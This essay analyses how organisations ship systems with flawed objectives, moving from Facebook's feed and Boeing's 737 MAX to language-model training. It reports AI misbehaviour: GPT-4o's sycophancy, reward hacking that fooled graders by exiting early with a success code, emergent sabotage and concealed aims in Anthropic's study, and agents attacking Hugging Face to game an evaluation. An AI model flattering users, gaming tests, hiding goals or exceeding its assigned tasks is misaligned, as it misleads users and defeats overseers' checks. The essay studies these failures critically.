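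Competition can put the first company to act cautiously at a disadvantage. A platform that tones down its feed may lose users if its rival doesn't do the same, though neither gains on the other if both do. Each may therefore wait for the other, even if both would prefer calmer feeds. Richard Mallah wrote in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe enough.

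There is less evidence for this pressure than for the others. Facebook feared that people would stop using it, and CarCorp feared that dealers would stop buying, but there is no record in either case of a rival forcing a particular decision. The fear may also be exaggerated. When researchers ranked hostile posts lower in people's feeds on X, they found no significant drop in use.

### Costs and blame that fall elsewhere

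Suppose a decision earns a company $10 million but carries a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, ten times the gain. But if the company expects to pay for only 5% of any damage, its expected cost is $5 million, so it still expects to profit. The remaining 95% is an externality, a cost that falls on people who didn't make the decision.

In the 2019 debate, Russell called externalities essentially the same problem as an incomplete objective, because they are damage to things the objective leaves out. He wrote that governments can measure and tax pollution, but that it is very hard to put a price on manipulating what people want or believe. The revenue limit that Reuters reported for Meta's fraud team fits his description of an externality, if the report is right, because scam victims bore the cost.

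Responsibility can also be divided so finely that no one checks the whole system. With the health software, the developer predicted costs, hospitals assumed that the patients in greatest need would benefit most, and doctors made many of the final decisions. The doctors corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing patients by predicted illness would have raised it to 29.2%.

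Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing the work under some conditions. If one person does the tasks that managers can measure and another does the rest, a strong bonus for the first does not distract the second. Facebook had a similar arrangement, with one team improving the feed and an integrity team limiting harm. But this works best when the two jobs are separate, and at Facebook a higher-scoring feed could create more work for the integrity team.

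People also sometimes have reasons not to find out. Kerr observes that companies rarely evaluate the management programmes they buy, because the department responsible for evaluating a programme is often the one that persuaded executives to pay for it. He says the reward system then rewards "ignorance". Written evidence of harm can also reach a court or newspaper, as happened with Facebook's memos, so a company that never studies the question has less that can be leaked.

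### How a warning becomes routine

A known fault can also come to seem acceptable because nothing terrible has happened yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas escaped past rubber seals in one of the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

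Engineers had first found heat damage to such a seal in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle had returned safely. After further flights, engineers and managers came to treat limited damage as an acceptable risk, and they judged later, worse damage against that new standard. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's own managers overruled them.

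Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. In her account, pressure to fly shaped what they considered normal, but they mostly followed accepted procedures. This matters for the sceptics' argument because the disaster happened in an organisation that tested carefully, knew that lives were at risk and employed some of the best engineers in the world.

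The closest parallel in the deployment record is the 2010 sell program. It had reportedly succeeded with larger orders, which would have made its rule look safer than it was.

### Which pressures acted in each case

In this table, plain text marks what documents, investigators or people involved have described. Italics mark an inference from what the organisation did, and a dash means there is little evidence either way.

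| Pressure | Facebook's feed | The 2010 sell program | Predictive policing | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Points for reactions that software could count | *Volume was easier to track than willing buyers* | *Recorded crime was easier to count than safety* | Moderators' scores measured agreement with auditors |
| Convenient data | Past likes and comments helped set the weights | *Volume figures arrived every minute* | Chicago's model used existing arrest records | – |
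| Translation of the aim | "Meaningful" became a points formula | Protection against losses became a 9% rule | Risk of being killed became a list for police visits | Less hate speech became a lower share of views |
| Short tests | Three tests before launch could not show how parties would adapt | *Earlier orders came in easier conditions* | No: the Los Angeles trial covered 510 days | – |
| Deadlines and targets | About a month to choose weights; repairs judged by MSI | *A falling market encouraged a quick sale* | – | Limit on the revenue the fraud team could cost (disputed by Meta) |
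| Competition | Fear that users would leave | – | – | *Strict checks might drive advertisers away* |
| Externalities | Parties described harm to politics | Small investors sold at absurd prices | People on Chicago's list were arrested more often | Victims bore the losses from scams |
| Divided responsibility | Separate ranking and integrity teams | The fund placed the order; a broker reportedly supplied the program | Researchers built the list; commanders decided its use | Contractors applied rules that Facebook wrote |
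| Normalisation of deviance | *Known faults stayed for years* | *Past success made the rule look safe* | – | *Missing most hate speech became routine* |

There is good evidence of translation problems, externalities and divided responsibility in all four cases, and none of these depends on anyone being incompetent. Normalisation of deviance is plausible in three of the cases, but nobody has studied any of them as closely as Vaughan studied NASA.

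### What pushes the other way

Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it does to others. In the 2019 debate, Bengio suggested going further by fining companies that hurt the common good even when they break no specific law. But a lawsuit requires a harm that someone can trace. Kerr notes that doctors risk a malpractice suit if they call a sick person healthy, but are rarely penalised for calling a healthy person sick. They therefore have reason to treat healthy people. Germany's law on illegal posts gave platforms a similarly one-sided incentive.

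Concern for reputation also has mixed effects. It seems to be part of why Facebook gave the "angry" reaction a weight of zero, but it can also lead companies to favour impressive statistics, such as a high proactive rate.

Professional norms sometimes stop a project that looks successful. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues had built a model that predicted coeliac disease with good accuracy, but then realised that the training data covered only people doctors already suspected of being ill. The clinic would use the model on everyone, and the team found no way round this mismatch, so it gave up the project. PredPol's refusal to predict drug crime is a similar case. Such decisions leave little public trace, so a record of failures will undercount them.

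Regulation can require safeguards that no firm would choose alone, such as the trading halts that American exchanges introduced after the flash crash. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess every year whether their services, including recommendation systems, endanger public goods such as elections or public health, and to act on what they find. Rules can also conflict with each other. The privacy law that kept exact credit scores from CarCorp protected borrowers but pushed the company towards a cruder proxy. And Knight Capital lacked trading controls that the law already required.

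### Errors or choices?

An organisation may leave something out of an objective by mistake, or because including it would cost money. LeCun told Russell that problems like Facebook's "have nothing to do with AI per se". He called them problems of law, economics, policy and ethics, and said societies have to give corporations incentives to serve the common good. He also conceded that efforts to correct corporations and governments occasionally fail, and considered such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI.

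Russell replied that a corporation itself maximises a fixed objective, profit. His example was the fossil fuel industry. Nobody created oil companies to endanger humanity, but by his account they foresaw global warming about five decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who wanted to stop it. On this view, the objective a company gives its AI omits whatever the company's own objective omits, and the company may be powerful enough to block the laws that LeCun relies on.

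Russell's description is too simple, because companies are often bad at pursuing their own goals. Kerr's insurer, for example, was overpaying its customers. But LeCun's answer also concedes more than he seemed to notice, because if a bad objective reflects the incentives of the company that built the system, the good sense of its engineers offers little protection.

Who was harmed, and what the organisation did once it knew, can help distinguish an error from a choice. The 2010 sale looks like an error, because it was costly for the fund itself. The health software was mostly an error too, since the manufacturer helped repair it as soon as researchers pointed out the problem. Chicago's police had no profit to protect, and their failure to plan how to help people on the list looks more like neglect than strategy. The limit on the fraud team was a choice, if Reuters described it correctly.

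Facebook's formula began as something close to an error, since the company did not set out to promote anger, but it later became partly a choice. Profit alone cannot explain why the "angry" weight outlasted employees' warnings, because activity did not fall when Facebook finally cut it to zero. A mistaken belief that the cut would reduce activity, or inertia, is a better explanation. The decision on reshares, however, was a deliberate trade-off, because Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend a fix if it would substantially reduce engagement.

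Outsiders may also mistake a deliberate choice for an error because the stated aim was never the real one. Kerr lists hypocrisy among his explanations, meaning that the people who set the rewards may be getting exactly what they want. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) argues, more charitably, that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward system that looks foolish may be deliberate. For example, a platform that needs both revenue and public trust could reward revenue and hope for trust.

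If the omissions were errors, the specification claim is false as stated, because competent people unintentionally left out important things. The correction claim is easier to defend, because developers who have made a mistake want much the same fix as their critics.

If the omissions were choices, they did not require stupidity, because an intelligent company can knowingly leave other people's interests out of an objective. Hiring better engineers or running more tests would not correct such omissions. Correction would depend on courts, regulators, customers and employees with enough power to insist on it.

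The two readings also differ in what they imply for very powerful AI. Developers have a selfish reason to avoid a disaster that would kill them too, so deliberate neglect of other people is weaker evidence about that case than about very large harms that fall mainly on outsiders. Errors are relevant to both, because a developer who does not know that something is missing cannot weigh the harm of leaving it out.

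## Have developers of language models shipped flawed objectives?

Developers train chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT on a very large number of separate judgements about which answers are better, and the full objective isn't written down anywhere. Facebook's engineers could look up how many points their formula gave for a comment, but a chatbot developer's employees have no formula in which they might spot something the judgements leave out.

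### How a language model gets its objective

ChatGPT runs on language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of writing, then on examples of good answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage. The model answers a prompt, and training scores the answer with several reward signals and makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave.

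A common kind of signal starts with human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which one a rater would prefer. In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training can turn a slight preference for flattery among raters into near-constant flattery by the model. Suppose two answers are equally useful, but one flatters the person who asked, and raters choose it 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score the flattering answer about 0.41 higher. Developers then train the language model to raise that score, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If the language model began by giving each answer half the time, it will end up giving the flattering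 one 1.5^(1/β) times as often as the other. It will therefore flatter 60% of the time when β is 1, matching the raters' preference, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

This behavior is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that exploits "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving its answers.

Other signals also have gaps. A user's thumbs-up records how the user felt at that moment, but not whether the advice turned out well. For programming tasks, developers often use an automatic grader that runs the model's code against a set of tests, and it can check only what whoever wrote the tests thought of.

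### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI rolled out a new version of the model on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations within about a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer account of 2 May, it explained that it had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

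OpenAI has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one.

| | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval has no weight | Total at 20% weight | Total at 40% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.80** | **0.74** | 0.68 |
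| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.66 | **0.72** |

If two changes each shift 20% of the weight to user approval, a team that tests each change separately will find that the frank answer still scores higher, even though the flattering answer scores higher when both changes are made.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, so Pinker and LeCun could fairly say that the developers had thought of the problem. But once users' clicks also counted, the main signal no longer discouraged flattery strongly enough. The episode resembles the driving rewards, whose crash penalties were too small, more than Facebook's formula, which ignored hostility altogether. It still counts against the specification claim, because the model's reward gave too little weight to something its makers had explicitly said they wanted.

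### Why the tests did not stop the launch

Before a launch, OpenAI scores a new model on sets of test questions, has experts chat with it, and runs an A/B test with a small number of users. It also runs safety evaluations that can block a release, but at the time these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The new version did well on the test questions, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI relied on the test results and launched it, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

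*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a less flattering account. It reports that by April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions. Four employees said that users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people excessively. Three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

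That account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. According to both, the people who approved the launch knew that experienced testers were uneasy.

The A/B test was a poor check because it measured whether users approved of the model, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on their approval. A model that flatters people will do well in both training and testing. One mistake about what approval means weakened both the objective and the test, which is a small example of barriers failing together.

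The decision was less obvious at the time than it looks now. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd models are common, that diagnosing one can be very hard, and that relying on impressions feels risky. A company that held back every model that some tester found strange might release very little. But OpenAI did not have to rely on impressions, because its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. A researcher had also described the danger in 2021.

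The testing claim fails for a different reason here than at Facebook, where trials could not have shown how publishers and parties would react to the new formula. At OpenAI, human testers noticed the problem before launch, but managers gave more weight to numbers that could not show it.

The episode is weaker evidence against the stakes claim. OpenAI checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It gave less attention to how a chatbot's personality affected users, and wrote afterwards that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. Some employees had worried about emotionally vulnerable users since 2020, when OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only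 foreseeable, it was foreseen". Developers may well take more care as the possible harm grows, but only if they recognise that the harm is serious.

### How quick was the correction?

OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the weekend and decided by Sunday that it needed to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to treat behaviour such as deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to consider letting volunteers try some models early, and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

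Sceptics can reasonably cite this as an example of correction working as it should. The company reversed its decision within days, without a leak or a court order, and publicly explained what had gone wrong. Facebook, by contrast, took about three years to remove the weight from its "angry" reaction.

However, the late-March version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) warned that sycophancy affected the whole industry and that small fixes would not remove it without bigger changes to how developers train models.

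OpenAI had also received an earlier warning. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders got many puzzling emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. In August, about five months after the emails, OpenAI released GPT-5, a default model that flattered less and pushed back against delusions. It had taken four or five days to correct the version that users mocked.

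The difference probably comes from how visible the two problems were. People who asked about a silly business idea and got lavish praise could see that something was wrong, and they complained in public. Someone whose delusions a chatbot encourages is more likely to be grateful. A company that relies on complaints and approval ratings to find faults will be slow to find one that its users enjoy.

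It is hard to say how much harm the sycophantic versions did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so most of the harm, if ChatGPT caused it, must have come from other versions. Some of these people might have had a crisis anyway, and a collection of cases cannot show how many. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, but the figure includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT.

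A month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, because lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more. But the correlation makes a rising return rate an unreliable sign that users are better off.

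The evidence that GPT-5 was an improvement is fairly good. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

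This is clearer evidence of competitive pressure than anything in the record on Facebook's feed. But a target for daily users is not the model's reward, and OpenAI could meet it by making a more useful product. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are a reasonable proxy for usefulness, but they also rise if people become dependent on the product.

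### The lawsuits and OpenAI's answers

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Seven more suits followed in November. According to Fortune (2025), they claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". In December the heirs of a Connecticut woman killed by her son also sued, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a case over those deaths.

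A California court began coordinating twelve of the cases in February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains that much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products. The families answer that OpenAI chose a design that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this was a defect.

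State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependence. OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that its protections for young people lead the industry (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that August.

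These are allegations, and lawyers have an incentive to describe an error as a choice. OpenAI's two explanations fit an error better, at least for the April update, because the company gained nothing from a version that embarrassed it within days. Keeping GG looks more like a choice, because OpenAI knew by then that GG was sycophantic but valued its other abilities.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that OpenAI responded to a case over a student's overdose by saying that the version of ChatGPT involved was no longer available. That is relevant to the correction claim, but it does not justify the original release. One of the newer suits concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. If the suit's allegations are right, the later repairs were incomplete.

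### When models learn to satisfy the grader

Automated tests are less vague than users' approval, but they can also be flawed objectives, because a program can pass them without doing the job. Suppose a developer asks a model for code that sorts any list of numbers, and the grader tries only three lists. Code that recognises those three lists and prints the right answers will get full marks. Researchers call this reward hacking.

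In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They took a model that had not yet had any safety training and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. One cheat was to make the program quit early with a code that signals success, so the grader recorded a pass without running the tests.

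The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its scores on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour rose sharply, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked it to help with a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, in half of its answers it reasoned privately about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims.

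Ordinary safety training, based on human ratings of conversations, only partly solved this. The model then behaved well in conversations similar to those in its training but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. A developer who tested the model only by chatting with it would have concluded that the training had worked.

Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in the safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated on almost every task, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This is probably because people who cheat in ordinary writing are often shown doing other bad things too, so a model that learns to cheat also learns to do those things,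 and telling it that cheating is allowed breaks the association. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique to train its Claude models.

The researchers made cheating easy by giving the model the methods and choosing vulnerable tasks, and no customer used the model. The study therefore cannot show how often such misbehaviour arises in products. But the tasks and graders were real, so one of the most safety-conscious developers had been using some graders that a model could fool.

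A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached this conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face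 hack* (2026). If so, this is evidence against the claim that competent developers avoid such problems.

### Don't these models understand what people mean?

Language models have strengthened Pinker's objection that a clever machine would grasp what its makers meant, because they can explain why flattery is bad for people and fill in much that an instruction leaves out. A current model asked to plan traffic through a town would probably take the primary school into account without a reminder. OpenAI reduced much of the April problem overnight by rewriting some instructions in ordinary language. Nobody could have adjusted Facebook's formula or the 2010 sell program that way.

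A model can represent what people want and still act on something else, because training rewards its behaviour rather than its understanding. OpenAI had taught GPT-4o the principles of a guide that discouraged sycophancy, but the April version was still sycophantic. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their reasoning considered both what the task allowed and how to get a passing score, and they pursued the score. LeCun's description of the agents as doing exactly what they were asked is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete.

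A better understanding of people can even make a flawed reward more dangerous, because a model that can predict what will please a particular user can more easily please that user without helping. Anthropic's experiment suggests a more hopeful use of the same ability, since a sentence telling the model it was allowed to cheat changed what it learned from cheating. But the sentence did not stop the cheating, so someone would still have to find and repair the faulty graders.

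## Are developers more careful when the stakes are higher?

Most of the systems described so far could not kill anyone directly, and a sceptic could reasonably reply that engineers are more careful with machines that can. LeCun's own comparisons are with aircraft and cars, two industries with long records that can be used to test this claim.

### How dangerous machines became safer

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die in an accident or attack. The risk was about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 and about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, even though Boeing's new 737 MAX crashed twice in the later period.

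Several institutions helped bring this about. Before airlines can carry passengers on a new model, its manufacturer must show a regulator that the design meets published standards. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), expects a failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA and the industry, investigates accidents and publishes their causes. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Bereaved families can sue, and a manufacturer with a dangerous aircraft loses orders.

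A passenger's life was worth as much in 1970 as in 2020, so high stakes alone cannot explain why the risk of dying on a flight fell almost fortyfold. Better engines and navigation explain part of the drop. But airlines around the world fly many of the same aircraft models, and Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk was more than 30 times higher in the countries with the worst safety records than in those with the best. Weaker regulation is one likely reason, along with poorer airports and equipment.

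Self-driving cars offer newer evidence for the stakes claim. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers compared the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Later updates, covering more than twice the distance, gave similar results.

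Waymo's staff made the comparison, and it depends on estimates of how many crashes people never report. The 56.7 million miles were also too few to compare deaths, since American drivers average about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, or fewer than one over that distance. Even so, the gap in injuries is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a commercial developer can be very careful with a machine that could easily kill people.

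Waymo also had outside reasons to be careful. Federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. In 2023 California suspended the permits of a competitor, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the company failed to fully disclose the incident to regulators. Cruise's owner, General Motors, abandoned the robotaxi business the next year. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and continued to do so after a first software fix. The school district complained, federal regulators opened an investigation, and Waymo recalled the software that December.

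### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
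| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclassified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
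| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the human operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would slow the car gently.

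Braking at once at the highest rate the software allowed, 7 metres per second squared, would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to roughly 17, ignoring the time that brakes take to build up force. (The software also limited how quickly that force could build up, and Uber quadrupled the limit after the crash.)

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, its system would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that Uber had removed a very useful safeguard.

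The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down. The NTSB called her failure to watch the road the probable cause, and cited Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The previous autumn, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no dedicated safety manager and rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using phones. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, which may have made the arrangement look safer than it was, as earlier flights had done for the space shuttle's seals.

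Only part of the fault lay in the objective. The braking rule was underspecified in the sense used here, because it gave no value to hitting someone less hard. Ignoring people who cross mid-block was a prediction error, and the operator's inattention was a failure of supervision. Uber could have foreseen the problem with jaywalkers, since it trained its operators to look out for them, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

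Arizona did little to make Uber careful. State bodies had collected no safety information from self-driving companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber stopped all its road tests after the fatal crash and resumed them nine months later. By then it had removed the delay, returned to two operators and found a way to run Volvo's braking alongside its own, all of which it could have done before the crash. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

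### Boeing's 737 MAX

Uber was new to building vehicles, but Boeing had made airliners for decades under one of the world's most demanding systems of regulation. Two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights the sensor in use gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the first flight, until the pilots lost control.

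Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours. That is 10,000 times as often as the standard of one in a billion, so an aircraft that depends on a single sensor must rely on its pilots to correct for the errors. If MCAS acted only when two independent sensors agreed, both would have to fail in the same hour, about once in 10 billion hours. In a fact sheet, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) described the reliance on one sensor as contrary to long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement.

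*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) traces much of this design to competition with Airbus's new A320neo. The report followed an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind employees of the schedule. In 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from testing of the MAX's electronics to save money.

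Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. In 2013 managers rejected an extra check on airspeed readings, partly because it might have led to simulator training. That year employees also planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact".

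People at Boeing had seen the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

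The employee who asked about the sensor was one of those the FAA had authorised to check Boeing's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". The committee found four cases in which such employees had not passed important information to the FAA, though not all broke the rules.

Boeing never classified MCAS as critical to safety, which would have brought closer scrutiny and probably more training. This weakens the claim that developers are more careful when the stakes are higher, because people can take extra care only over dangers they acknowledge, and acknowledging this one would have been expensive for Boeing.

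Boeing and the FAA were also slow to correct the problem. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It reminded pilots how to switch off the controls that MCAS used and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second aircraft crashed before the repair was ready. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

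This was mainly a failure of design rather than of the software's objective. MCAS had the sensible purpose of preventing too steep an angle, but on the fatal flights it acted when the angle was not too steep. The design trusted one sensor's reading and assumed that pilots would cope. The programme's goals are a better example of an underspecified objective. Its targets for schedule, cost and amount of training were easy to measure, and the team met them with a dangerous aircraft.

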